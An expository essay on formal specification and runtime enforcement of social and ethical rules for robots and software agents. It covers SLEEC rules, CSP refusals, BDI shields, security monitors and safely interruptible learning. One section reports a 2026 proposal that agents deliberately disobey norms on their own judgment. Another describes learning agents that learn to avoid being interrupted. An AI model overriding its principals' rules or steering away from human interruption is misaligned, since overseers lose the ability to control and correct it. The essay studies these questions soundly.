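A robot in someone's home may have to decline a request even when it understands the request, for instance when a user who is not dressed asks it to open the curtains. Researchers at the University of York call the rules for such cases SLEEC rules, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) presents a language for writing these rules and a method for checking them, and applies both to two robots. One is a drone that looks for fires at a warehouse, films them for a remote operator and sprays water until the fire brigade arrives. The other helps a person with a physical impairment to dress, calls for support after a fall and controls the curtains.

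### From an English rule to a process

*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) states the curtain rule in English. When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it should open them. If the user is undressed, it should leave them closed and explain why. But if the user is highly distressed, it should open them anyway. A condition that cancels or replaces the basic duty is called a defeater.

The SLEEC language introduces each defeater with "unless". With shorter names, Yaman and colleagues' version of the rule is:

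```
when OpenRequest then Open within 60 seconds
  unless undressed then Refuse within 30 seconds
  unless distress > medium then Open within 60 seconds
```

Capitalised names stand for events, which happen at an instant, and lowercase names stand for measures, which are values the robot can query at any time. If several defeaters apply, the last one takes precedence, so the robot opens the curtains for a user who is both undressed and highly distressed.

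A tool then translates the rule into tock-CSP. CSP (communicating sequential processes) is a process algebra that describes a component by the events in which it will take part. The timed version adds an event called tock, which marks the passing of one time unit, here a second. Slightly simplified, the translation is:

```
Curtains = Trigger ; Respond ; Curtains
Trigger  = OpenRequest → Skip □ Open → Trigger □ Refuse → Trigger
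Respond  = read undressed and distress, then
           if distress > medium then 60 ◀ (Open → Skip)
           else if undressed then 30 ◀ (Refuse → Skip)
           else 60 ◀ (Open → Skip)
```

The arrow means "and then", the semicolon means one process runs after another, and `Skip` means the process finishes. The box □ lets the environment choose between options. `60 ◀ P` means P must begin within 60 tocks.

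The process is weaker than the English sentence. It reads both measures only once, immediately after the request. If the user takes off a shirt ten seconds later, the rule still requires the robot to open the curtains within the minute. After `Refuse`, the process returns to `Trigger`, which permits `Open` at any time. The rule therefore guarantees a notice of refusal, but the robot could open the curtains a second later and still comply.

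An additional rule, `when Refuse then not Open within 5 minutes`, would keep the curtains closed. But if the user gets dressed and asks again after one minute, the original rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 60 seconds, while the new rule forbids it for another four minutes. The ban should last until the user is dressed, but in this language a ban can end only after a fixed time. The language doesn't allow permanent bans either, because they would disable one of the robot's capabilities. Yaman and colleagues report that this was the main restriction raised by the experts who wrote rules for their study.

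### What a process refuses

A CSP process refuses every event that it could take part in but does not offer. The theory describes each process by its traces and its failures. A failure is a pair (s, X), which means that after the trace s, the process can be in a state where it refuses every event in the refusal set X, however long its environment offers them.

Two small processes show why traces are not enough:

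`Willing = open → Stop`

`MayRefuse = (open → Stop) ⊓ Stop`

`Stop` does nothing except let time pass, and ⊓ is a choice that the process makes without outside influence. Both processes may open the curtains once, and neither has to do so by any particular time, so their traces are the same. But when a user wants the curtains open, `Willing` always takes part, while `MayRefuse` may never do so. Only `MayRefuse` has the failure (⟨⟩, {open}), where ⟨⟩ is the empty trace.

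A specification for declining can therefore contain two kinds of condition:

- the robot must refuse e after s: s followed by e is not a trace
- the robot must not refuse e after s: (s, {e}) is not a failure

Checking traces can show that a robot declines when it should, but showing that it doesn't decline when it should help requires refusal sets.

Deferring e means refusing it for n tocks and then offering it. `Wait(n)` lets exactly n tocks pass and then finishes.

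| Process | Before n tocks have passed | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `e → Stop` | Offers e | Offers e |
| `Wait(n) ; e → Stop` | Refuses e | Offers e |
| `Stop` | Refuses e | Refuses e |
| `Wait(n) ; ((e → Stop) ⊓ Stop)` | Refuses e | May offer or refuse e |

The bottom row shows a robot that asks its user to wait five minutes and then may or may not respond. It has the same traces as a robot that always responds after the wait.

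One rule makes the drone defer flying home for five minutes after it sounds its alarm, because its operators may be standing there. The translation is `Wait(300)`, after which the process offers `GoHome` again. But during `Wait(300)` the process offers none of the events that the rule mentions, so the rule as printed also forbids a second alarm, which the English version does not forbid.

### Conflicts, redundancies and violations

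Yaman and colleagues check their rules with FDR, a model checker that compares processes by refinement. One process refines another if every trace of the first is also a trace of the second. A stricter form, failures refinement, also compares refusals.

To find conflicts, FDR runs two rules in parallel and requires both to take part in every event they share. The rules conflict if they can reach a state where no event except tock can ever follow, or where even tock is impossible. One rule requires the drone to fly home within a minute if its battery is critical and the air is cooler than 25°C. FDR found that this rule conflicts with the five-minute ban on flying home. In its counterexample, the battery becomes critical at 20°C and the alarm sounds 13 seconds later. After another 47 seconds the drone must fly home, but the ban still has more than four minutes to run.

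Some conflicts depend on how the translation treats alternatives. Two sample rules respond to a critical battery. With a person nearby and the air at 33°C, one requires the drone to go home and the other requires it to sound its alarm. As the rules are written in English, the drone could do both. FDR reports a conflict because each rule lists the other's event among its own alternatives and refuses it while a different alternative is required.

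For a larger test, five experts in psychology, ethics, law and engineering wrote rules for both robots. Yaman and colleagues added 4 sample rules for the drone and 7 synthetic ones for the dressing robot.

| | Drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules at the start | 17 | 21 |
| Conflicts | 8 | 3 |
| Redundancies | 22 | 6 |
| Rules after revision | 9 | 16 |
| Rules checked against the design | 2 | 5 |
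| Rules that the design violated | 1 | 1 |

The experts accepted every reported conflict and redundancy as genuine, but few could have been deep moral disagreements. The dressing robot's conflicts arose mainly because several experts had written the same rule using different names for the robot's capabilities.

These models are small. The tool compares rules in pairs and skips pairs that share no events, so for the dressing robot it checked 49 of the 210 possible pairs. Yaman and colleagues expect a robot to need tens of rules rather than hundreds. Long deadlines make checking harder because each second adds a tock event.

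The drone's design violated a rule about critical batteries. When a person is nearby and the temperature is above a set limit, the rule requires the drone to sound the alarm, but it flew home instead. The dressing robot's violation involved a rule that defers a call for support by two minutes if the user abandons dressing, so that the user can agree to try again. The designers had also required a call within one minute of a fall. FDR found a run in which the user falls and then abandons dressing, so the robot must call within one minute of the fall but must not call until two minutes after the user abandons dressing.

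A domain expert chose to relax the one-minute deadline, which makes a person who has fallen wait longer for help. An earlier preprint, *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023), describes what looks like a better repair, which is to treat a call after a fall and a call about dressing as separate events so each can keep its own deadline.

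In the 2025 version, the rule about falls itself contains the one-minute deadline, yet the article reports no conflict between that rule and the two-minute deferral. This is correct under the definition of a conflict, because one way to meet the deadline remains: the user can agree within the minute to try again, which ends the deferral. But the robot cannot make the user agree. As with the reachable stop under Article 14, an acceptable future may exist that the system cannot bring about.

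The check of a design against a rule uses traces refinement. As with a stop command, this means it detects a missing response only if the rule has a deadline. The drone's rule about critical batteries has no deadline, so a drone that read its sensors and then neither flew home nor sounded its alarm would have passed.

(FDR also confirmed that the dressing robot satisfies the curtain rule. The article describes a design that refuses the request if the user is undressed or highly distressed, whereas the rule requires open curtains for a highly distressed user. A model that worked this way should have failed, so the description is probably wrong.)

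### Two robots that block each other

A shared event happens only if every process that shares it takes part. If one robot refuses the shared events in X and another refuses those in Y, the pair refuses all of X ∪ Y.

Suppose two robots help a user get dressed. Robot A holds the coat, while robot B steadies the user and closes the curtains. Dressing needs both robots, and so does closing the curtains, because A has to move out of the way. A has a privacy rule and refuses to start dressing the user until the curtains are closed. B refuses to darken the room until the coat is on, because its rule is to prevent falls.

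`A = close → dress → Stop`

`B = dress → close → Stop`

Each robot can do its work with a cooperative partner, and each robot's rule requires its refusal. But when the two are combined, A refuses `dress` and B refuses `close`, so only tocks can occur and the user waits without a coat.

A refusal message lets A do something else:

`A = ask → (close → dress → Stop □ refuse → callCarer → Stop)`

`B = (ask → refuse → B) □ (dress → close → Stop)`

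After `ask`, A offers `close` and `refuse`, but B offers only `refuse`. That event therefore happens, and A calls a carer. B has to accept the question in order to decline the request, so `ask` must be an event that B never refuses for long. (Protocols between language-model agents have a "rejected" task state for a similar purpose.)

A timeout also works, even with the original B:

`A = (close → dress → Stop) □ (Wait(60) ; callCarer → Stop)`

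After 60 tocks, A can also call a carer. B cannot block `callCarer` because it takes no part in it. The SLEEC language uses `otherwise` to express such fallbacks. One of the drone's rules uses it to require a flight home if the alarm has not sounded within two seconds.

The message tells A at once that B has declined. With only a timeout, A waits a minute and cannot distinguish a refusal from a crash. But the message needs a working connection, and CSP makes communication look easier than it is by treating it as a shared event in which both robots take part at the same instant. An unreliable network cannot guarantee this, as the two generals problem shows. A realistic model would include the radio link as a third process that may lose messages, and A would then need the timeout as well. Either way, the user still has no coat, and the carer has to decide which rule to set aside.

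Larger groups can deadlock even if every pair in them works. In a classic puzzle, philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on the same side, they all wait forever. The sample script on *FDR4*, Cocotec's home page for the checker, defines eight philosophers and correctly asserts that a single one never deadlocks, but this doesn't show whether the whole table can.

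Checking SLEEC rules in pairs can miss a ring of the same kind. Suppose three rules have the same trigger:

- one requires a, and refuses c until a has happened
- one requires b, and refuses a until b has happened
- one requires c, and refuses b until c has happened

In any pair, one rule can go ahead and thereby release the other. All three together are stuck.

### Disobedience with a reason

A defeater covers an exception that somebody foresaw. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that nobody can foresee every exception outside small, controlled environments, and that an intelligent agent should therefore be able to violate a norm on purpose. In one of their examples, a user orders a robot guide dog forward at a green light, but the robot detects a car running a red light and moves the other way.

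They distinguish four types of disobedience according to why the agent disobeys, how openly it does so, and its attitude to punishment. The institution, meaning whoever monitors and enforces the norms, responds differently to each type.

| Type | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | Sanction, and an audit of the monitoring |
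| Justified exception | The guide dog disobeys to avoid the car | Record the violation and waive the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post banned images that help with detecting breast cancer | Sanction, and a review of the norm |
| Trolling | A car always speeds to show that its owner can afford the fines | Sanction, with no influence on the norm |

To get a waiver, the agent must offer a justification that is relevant, fits its account of events and does not contradict reliable evidence. The enforcement policy must also permit a waiver in such circumstances.

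The agent decides whether to disobey by comparing its options in pairs. For options a and b, JW(a, b) is the weight of the reasons for choosing a over b, and RW(a, b) is the weight of the reasons against choosing b over a.

- a is acceptable against b if JW(a, b) ≥ RW(b, a)
- a is required against b if RW(a, b) > JW(b, a)

In a worked example, an agent compares posting the banned images as an open protest with obeying the ban. The protest is acceptable because 8 ≥ 3, and required because 5 > 4. If one of the reasons behind the 5 weighed one point less, the protest would still be acceptable but not required. The numbers are illustrative, and the paper gives no method for measuring them.

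An agent that may break a rule cannot pass a refinement check against that rule. An engineer could still verify a weaker property:

`always (violation → within d reason recorded)`

This property does not guarantee that the reason is good. If the guide dog mistakes a shadow for a car, its log will record a car, and the institution may have no better evidence. Slavkovik and colleagues have not implemented their design, and they acknowledge that the design implicitly treats the institution as infallible.

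Other work from 2026 gives robots less freedom. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime*, enforce SLEEC rules on firefighting drones as they operate. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) represents the rules as an abstract state machine, a model that at each step carries out every rule whose conditions hold. Under strict enforcement, a robot in an unforeseen emergency can depart from a rule only if someone changes the rule. De Sanctis and colleagues' method lets people add and remove rules while the system runs, but a guide dog facing a car has no time to wait for a rule change. For a robot that opens curtains, enforcement with carefully chosen defeaters seems better, because an engineer can find a bad exception more easily in a written rule than in a set of weights.

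### Choosing the rules and sensing their conditions

A sceptic could object that the hard part comes before formal checking, when someone has to choose the rules and the robot has to sense whether their conditions hold.

The dressing robot's rule about falls supports the objection. After a fall, the robot must call for support within a minute, `unless not assent`, `unless emergency`. Yaman and colleagues explain that the robot needs the user's assent except in an emergency. But in their language, a defeater with no response cancels the duty, and the last defeater takes precedence. So the formal rule does not require a call in an emergency. To require one, the last line would have to be `unless emergency then SupportCalled within 1 minute`. The design passed the check against this rule because a robot that calls for support also complies.

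*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a tool that could catch such an error. It checks whether a set of rules allows behaviour that someone has listed as undesirable, and whether the rules exclude desirable behaviour. Someone would first have to list as undesirable the case in which a user has an emergency and the robot does not call for help.

In the preprint, Yaman and colleagues leave identifying the rules to a separate process, which derives them from general principles and the needs of the people involved. More recent work joins this process to the later stages. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) follows the dressing robot from the collection of rules to the checking of its design. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) starts earlier, with the human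 values that the rules should serve.

This is a reasonable answer about the rules. Formal checking gave the experts specific conflicts to discuss and resolve, although it doesn't choose good rules. The answer is weaker on sensing. The language assumes that every measure is available immediately, but Yaman and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may have to infer distress from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice. If the robot mistakes an undressed person for a dressed one in one case out of 50, it opens the curtains on them in those cases and still complies with the rule, because the rule refers only to the robot's reading. In the preprint, the researchers said they planned to add probabilities to the language.

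The existing language already allows a partial repair, because a measure can have more than two values:

```
measure undressed: scale(no, unsure, yes)

unless undressed > no then AskUser within 10 seconds
unless undressed > unsure then Refuse within 30 seconds
```

With these defeaters, the robot asks when it is unsure and declines only when it is confident that the user is undressed. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* uses fuzzy logic, in which a condition such as "highly distressed" can be true to a degree. The robot must still either open the curtains or leave them closed, so someone has to decide what degree of distress is enough.

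## Software agents whose plans are suspended and resumed

The care robot's curtain rule refers only to what the robot believes about the user. Some researchers deliberately restrict their proofs in the same way, proving that an agent chooses correctly given its beliefs and treating the accuracy of those beliefs as a separate problem.

The agents follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. Beliefs are the agent's stored information about itself, other agents and the world, and they may be wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. In a BDI program, these psychological terms refer to entries in lists.

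A programmer gives the agent plans, each with a triggering event, a condition on the agent's beliefs and a series of steps. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) gives the example of a plan for the goal of eating. The plan applies if the agent believes it has money but no food, and the steps are to go to the shop, buy food, go home and eat.

The agent repeats a cycle in which it takes in perceptions and messages, selects an event, chooses a plan that applies to that event, and carries out a step of one of its intentions. In the running program, an intention is a partly executed plan, and the agent usually has several. It can suspend one and continue with the others, so it can defer a task without stopping altogether.

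### Verifying choices instead of outcomes

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, replace requirements on the world with requirements on the agent's beliefs:

- `always not bad` becomes `always B not bad`
- `eventually good` becomes `eventually B good`

B means that the agent believes the statement. Unlike Halpern's K, it does not imply that the statement is true. (It is also looser than the belief that Fruzsa and colleagues defined for groups with faulty members.) Fisher and colleagues add a condition on intentions:

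`B (p → eventually bad) → not I p`

If the agent believes that achieving p would eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend p.

To prove that an agent never makes a choice it believes to be unsafe, an engineer needs only a list of the perceptions and messages the agent can receive. Proving that nothing bad ever happens would require a model of everything that could cause it, including the weather and other vehicles. The perceptions and messages are usually yes-or-no signals, because separate control software handles exact speeds and positions and alerts the agent only when, for instance, a value crosses a threshold. The model checker tries every combination of these signals, so nobody has to predict which ones will occur. Ten signals have 1,024 combinations at each step, which is a large but finite number.

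The model checker, AJPF, also runs the agent's actual program, so it needs no translation by hand, unlike Krook and colleagues' check with SPIN. Dennis and colleagues note that AJPF is typically much slower.

In the work on the British Rules of the Air, the rule against taxiing without permission became:

`always (B taxiing → B clearance given)`

The agent therefore defers taxiing until it believes that it has clearance. The formula still holds if the agent acts on a clearance meant for another aircraft, or if the aircraft is rolling across the apron but the agent does not believe that it is taxiing.

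Fisher and colleagues accept this limit. They argue that no model of the real world is perfect, and that we call a person's behaviour safe if they competently made the safest choice they could with the information available. A verified agent may still cause an accident, but it will not choose an action it believes will cause one. Attempting such proofs also uncovers errors. When they tried to prove that a satellite would always return to its path, they found that a request arriving during a repair could make the satellite try to move to two places at once.

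However, an agent with fewer beliefs passes more easily under this approach. An agent that never forms beliefs about whether people are nearby will never move while believing that someone is nearby. The proof therefore also needs a list of the facts about which the agent must form beliefs, with evidence of how often it gets them right. Fisher and colleagues describe checking the accuracy of beliefs as a separate analysis, which they leave to others.

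Engineers can combine proofs about single agents by assume-guarantee reasoning, as with the robotaxi fleet. In one example, a searching robot finds earthquake survivors and a lifting robot removes the rubble. Fisher and colleagues assumed that whenever the lifting robot intends to free someone, it eventually believes that the rubble is gone. Under that assumption, they proved that if the lifting robot receives a message about a trapped person, it will eventually believe that the person is free. The proof begins when the message arrives, so it does not cover lost messages.

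### Shields that suspend a plan

Model checking examines an agent's choices before deployment, while a shield monitors one of the agent's plans as it runs and intervenes if the plan would violate a formula. Earlier shields made the plan fail, but those in *Reliable Intention Selection in BDI Agents with Recovery Shields* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2025) suspend it and let it resume later.

The programmer attaches a formula in linear temporal logic to a plan, and the shield checks the formula against a trace of the beliefs that the agent adds or removes and the goals that it adopts or drops. The shield does not record actions, because recovering from an action such as moving an object or sending a message requires different measures in each application. Earlier shields recorded only events from their own plan, but the new ones also record events from the agent's other plans and from other agents,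 once those events have reached the agent.

If the plan's next step would break the formula, the shield holds that step back. Suppose a plan adds belief b and then adopts goal g, but the formula requires that belief c follow immediately after b. Only another agent can supply c. The shield suspends the plan before it adopts g and resumes it once c arrives.

If an outside event has already broken the formula, holding back the next step does not help. The agent then generates a recovery shield, which states when the plan may resume. It finds the event at which the trace first violated the formula and takes that event and all later ones up to the suspension. For each of them it requires the opposite. If another agent added belief c and removed belief d, the recovery formula is:

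`eventually (c removed) and eventually (d added)`

When both have happened, the plan resumes. Its original shield receives all the events that occurred during the suspension, so that it can detect any new problem.

### A booking at the dentist's

Ferrando and Cardoso demonstrate this with three agents: a human, an assistant and a dentist. The human asks the assistant to book an appointment for 15:00. The assistant's plan is to send the request to the dentist, wait for confirmation and report success. Its shield enforces the formula:

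`always not (blocked(15) added)`

One second later, the human tells the assistant that the slot is blocked, because a friend has suggested going to the cinema. The assistant suspends the plan and generates a recovery shield with the formula `eventually (blocked(15) removed)`. Five seconds later, the friend cancels, the human unblocks the slot, and the assistant resumes and finishes the plan.

The evaluation consists of this one scenario. Ferrando and Cardoso's working prototype, built for the agent platform JaCaMo, inserts a check before every step of a shielded plan. They report no measurements of how much the checks slow the agent down and no comparison with plans that fail without being suspended. They also write a formula for booking a blood test that requires fasting, but do not report running it. The scenario shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often it would help.

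The example's formula also fits the mechanism poorly. It is a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, so nothing that happens after a violation can repair it. Unblocking the slot cancels the block's effect, but the block stays in the trace. Under the published rules, the resumed plan gets its shield back with the old trace intact, so the shield should report the same violation at the next step. The prototype presumably handles this differently, since the plan finishes.

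A better formula would restrict what the assistant does, rather than what the human may tell it:

`always (booking step → not blocked(15))`

Only a step of the assistant's own plan can violate this formula, and the shield can hold that step back. The plan could continue as soon as the slot was free and would not need a recovery formula.

The suspension also comes too late to stop the request to the dentist. In the printed program, the assistant sends it before the human blocks the slot, and the dentist confirms about a second after receiving it. The shield holds back only the assistant's remaining steps, which are to wait for the confirmation and report success. If the friend never cancelled, the dentist would still expect the user at 15:00. To prevent that, the assistant would have to send the dentist a cancellation, which the shields do not generate.

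### What a monitor can enforce

Computer security has a theory of which requirements a monitor can enforce. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers monitors that examine each step of a program just before it happens and either allow it or end the run. One such monitor ends a program that tries to send a message after reading a file.

These monitors can enforce only safety properties, because they must decide whether to allow each step based on the run so far, without information about what comes next. If a violation could still be corrected later, ending the run might cut off an acceptable one, and allowing the step might let through a bad one. Schneider illustrates the limit with a shop that takes payment. A monitor can prevent the shop from doing anything else between payment and delivery, but it cannot make the shop deliver, because the shop may stop.

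*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes monitors that can do more than end a run, which is all a truncation automaton can do, as in Schneider's work. A suppression automaton can also drop individual actions, an insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can do both. Good enforcement, in their definition, is sound (the output always satisfies the requirement) and transparent (runs that already satisfy the requirement keep their meaning). Without the transparency condition, a monitor could enforce every prohibition by suppressing all actions.

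If transparency means that an acceptable run must pass through step by step without any change, the extra powers add nothing for a program that may do anything, and every type of monitor can enforce only safety properties. The extra powers help when the monitor may replace a run with an equivalent one. Suppose cable car passengers must show a ticket either before or after boarding. If a passenger boards first, a truncation automaton has no good option, because the passenger may or may not show a ticket later. An insertion automaton can add the action "show ticket to driver" before the boarding, and it does no harm if the passenger shows the ticket again later.

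An edit automaton can also hold back a series of actions until it has verified that the whole series is acceptable. Suppose a program must eventually close every transaction it opens, which is a liveness property. The monitor withholds the opening and every action after it until the closing arrives, then releases them together. If the closing never arrives, the monitor releases none of them.

This works only if interaction with the outside world can be delayed. Khoury and Hallé (2015), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, quote an example from Ligatti's later work: a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide not to send the email. The assistant's request to the dentist is the same kind of action.

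A monitor may also be unable to prevent some actions. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) therefore distinguishes actions that the monitor controls from those it only observes, such as the tick of a clock. Khoury and Hallé refine this distinction into four types of action: controllable actions, which a monitor can both suppress and insert; suppressible actions, which it can only suppress; insertable actions, which it can only insert; and observable actions, which it can neither suppress nor insert.

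In these terms, halting, deferring and declining require different powers:

| Requirement | What the monitor must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Decline an action | Suppress it every time the program attempts it |
| Inform the requester of a refusal | Insert a notice |
| Defer an action | Suppress it now, then insert it later or let the program try again |
| Halt | Suppress every action until an authorised restart |
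| Halt in a safe state | Also insert actions such as braking or pulling over |

Declining is the easiest of the three to enforce if the monitor examines the action before it takes effect. However, a monitor that can only end the program must do so to decline a single action. Halting can be harder than it looks, because a monitor that blocks every command to a moving car also blocks the command to brake.

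### Deadlines that depend on someone else

Basin and colleagues compare two requirements with the same time limit:

- After a failed login, nobody may log in for 3 time units.
- The system must answer every request within 3 time units, unless it stops first.

Both rules are safety properties. A monitor can enforce the login rule by suppressing logins until enough time has passed, but it cannot enforce the rule about answers. After a request and three ticks of the clock, the run is still acceptable because the answer may arrive before the next tick. If the fourth tick comes first, the rule is broken, and the monitor cannot prevent a tick. Ending the run earlier would also end runs in which the answer was about to arrive.

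Schneider had noticed the same problem with limits in seconds, but pointed out that a limit in program steps is enforceable, because the monitor can stop the program before it exceeds the limit. Stopping the program satisfies the requirement as written, but the person who made the request still has no answer.

Basin and colleagues' monitors can only end a run, but a more powerful monitor can enforce some deadlines by triggering the required action. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) describes a model in which some events are "causable", meaning that the monitor can make the system carry them out. If the required action is an automatic reply from the system, the monitor can trigger it just before the deadline.

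That doesn't work when the answer has to come from another party. The monitor in a robotaxi can time a remote assistant's reply, but it cannot force one. It can enforce the weaker requirement that the car receive an answer or complete a fallback within d, because the car performs the fallback itself. If parking takes 20 seconds and d is 60 seconds, the monitor has to order the car to park after 40 seconds without an answer.

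A monitor can still detect that another party's decision was late. In *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026), the time allowed for that decision depends on the situation when the request is made, so the software calculates the deadline then and records it with the request. The monitor only has to compare the time of the decision with the recorded deadline. The result is useful evidence about who caused a delay, but it comes too late to help the vehicle that was waiting.

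### Monitors that observe only part of a system

Schneider suggests giving each computer in a distributed system its own monitor. Each monitor has to trust only its own machine, and the monitors need to exchange little or no information. This works as long as all the events mentioned in a rule occur on the same machine.

Many rules involve events on several agents. Suppose robot A must not be in a corridor at the same time as robot B, and each robot's monitor records only its own movements. A's monitor records that A entered at 12:00:05. This does not show whether the robots were in the corridor together, so the monitor's verdict must be "unknown". It may report a violation only if every run that fits its observations contains one. In Halpern's terms, the monitor must know that the rule was broken.

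B's monitor can send its own record, but that may not settle the matter either. Suppose the two clocks differ by at most 2 seconds:

| B left, by its own clock | Were both robots in the corridor? |
|---|---|
| 12:00:01 | No |
| 12:00:04 | Unknown |
| 12:00:09 | Yes |

In the middle row, the records are only 1 second apart, so B may have left before or after A entered. More accurate clocks would reduce this uncertainty, and a message can remove it. If B sends a notice after leaving, and A enters only after receiving it, B must have left first, whatever the clocks show.

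(Even a monitor that observes everything may have to answer "unknown", because some requirements concern what a system could do. Xuereb (2026), in *Extending the Limits of Monitorability*, gives the example that a server able to begin by receiving a query must not also be able to begin by closing the connection. No single run can show a violation, because each run begins in only one way. Two runs of the same server can.)

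Monitors that only detect violations can exchange their records afterwards. A monitor that enforces the corridor rule has to decide before A enters, so it must treat "unknown" as either permission or prohibition. Permission risks a collision, so the monitor should hold A back until B's notice arrives. If the network loses the notice, A waits even though the corridor is empty.

Ferrando and Cardoso avoid these questions by assuming that an agent observes every event relevant to its shield. They leave partial observation, and shields shared by several agents, to future work. The assumption matters in their dentist example. If the network lost the message that blocks the slot, the assistant would still finish the booking. If it lost the later message that unblocks the slot, the assistant's plan would remain suspended.

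One of their formulas requires the agent to adopt goal g immediately after adding belief b. The formula is violated if any message from another agent arrives in between, even an unrelated one. Specifying what must happen "next" is therefore risky in a distributed system, and it is safer to require that the plan itself take no other step between adding b and adopting g.

### Plans that never resume

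A plan starves if it waits forever while the rest of the system carries on. The requirement that rules this out is:

`always (suspended → eventually resumed)`

This is a liveness property, so the assistant's log looks the same whether the user will unblock the slot in five seconds or never.

Ferrando and Cardoso acknowledge that a suitable recovery condition may not exist and that the one their method generates may contain unnecessary requirements. Suppose that between the block and the suspension the assistant also learns that it is raining. The recovery formula would then require the assistant to drop that belief too, so even if the user unblocked the slot, the booking would stay suspended until the rain ended.

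Suspended plans can also block each other. If one is waiting for a belief to be removed, and the only plan that would remove it is waiting for the first, neither resumes, just as the two dressing robots each refused the other's action.

A suspended plan may starve, meaning it never resumes, even though its condition comes true again and again. An agent that keeps checking from time to time whether a corridor is free will notice if the corridor becomes free and stays free, but if it is free only for short periods, every check might fall when it is occupied. To rule that out, an engineer has to assume strong fairness, which here means that a plan that could resume infinitely often eventually does.

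Recovery shields record events as they occur, so they do not miss a brief change. But they may resume a plan after the change has been reversed. With the formula for c and d above, another agent could remove c, add it again and then restore d. Both parts of the formula would then be true even though c was back.

To prove that no plan starves, an engineer would therefore have to assume that:

- every recovery condition eventually comes true and stays true
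- the news of it reaches the agent
- the agent eventually gives every plan that can run a turn
- no group of plans is waiting in a circle

Agent programmers can ensure fair scheduling and check plans for circular dependencies, but the other two conditions depend on people and networks. A model checker such as AJPF, which tries every possible sequence of perceptions, would find a run in which the user never unblocks the slot.

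A deadline removes the need for most of these assumptions:

`always (suspended → within D (resumed or dropped))`

Dropping a plan is the agent's own action, so its monitor can enforce this formula with a timer. The published shields have no such limit. For the dentist appointment, D has to end well before 15:00, so that the dentist can still offer the slot to someone else. If D is short, the agent abandons some plans that would soon have resumed, but a long D keeps the requester waiting.

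When D runs out, the agent stops deferring and declines. It must then notify the user that the booking has failed and send the dentist a cancellation, because the dentist has already confirmed.

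## Learning agents that people may interrupt

Suspending a BDI agent's plan does not change the plan, because a programmer wrote it. A reinforcement learning agent instead learns what to do by trying actions and adjusting its behaviour to collect more numerical reward. When a person stops such an agent in the middle of a task, it loses the reward it would have earned, so it may learn to avoid the situations in which people stop it.

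*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it receives no reward. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, ignoring the walk. The robot obeys every stop command, but it learns to stay indoors even though its owner considers the boxes outside more important.

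Interrupting one agent can also affect what other agents learn. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. The cars earn reward for speed and lose a little for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is close. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, although nobody has ever interrupted it. When it snows and Adam wants to brake, he is afraid to, even though his brake pedal still works.

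### Learning as if nobody would interrupt

Orseau and Armstrong describe interruptions with three components: a rule for when to interrupt, a policy the agent follows while interrupted, and a probability θ that the agent complies. An interruption replaces the agent's action, so the learning algorithm processes the replacement as if the agent had chosen it.

A learning agent is safely interruptible if, for every interruption rule and every interruption policy, θ can rise towards 1 in a way that still lets the agent's own policy become optimal for a world without interruptions. The agent should learn its task as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

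Whether a learner meets this definition can depend on a small detail of its algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step they move the old value some way towards a target, where r is the reward, s′ the next state and γ a discount that makes later rewards count for less:

- Q-learning: `r + γ × (value of the best action in s′)`
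- Sarsa: `r + γ × (value of the action actually taken in s′)`

Q-learning is safely interruptible because its update target does not depend on what a person forces the agent to do next, whereas Sarsa's does. In Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample, an agent can earn 0.9 at every step by staying where it is, or 1 at every step by moving back and forth between two states. With γ = 0.5, the discounted returns are 1.8 for staying and 2 for moving. If a person interrupts at least half the visits to the second state, the return for moving falls below 1.75, and Sarsa learns to stay. The repair is to compute Sarsa's target using the action the agent would have chosen in the next state without the interruption.

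Under this definition, a stop button can't be fully reliable while the agent is learning. An agent that always complies in some state never learns what its other actions there would do, so θ has to stay below 1. The proofs work for θ = 1 − c/log t, for example, where t is the number of steps so far and c is between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the agent still ignores about 7% of stop commands after a million steps. A smaller c reduces this but slows exploration. An engineer who needs every command to work can set θ to 1 from the start and give up the guarantee of optimal learning. That is often a good trade, because exploration can be dangerous, as it is for a robot near the edge of a cliff.

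An agent also should not act as if no interruption will come when one is scheduled. If people switch a robot off at 2 am every night, it should not begin a delicate job at 1:59. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### Learning from another agent's interruptions

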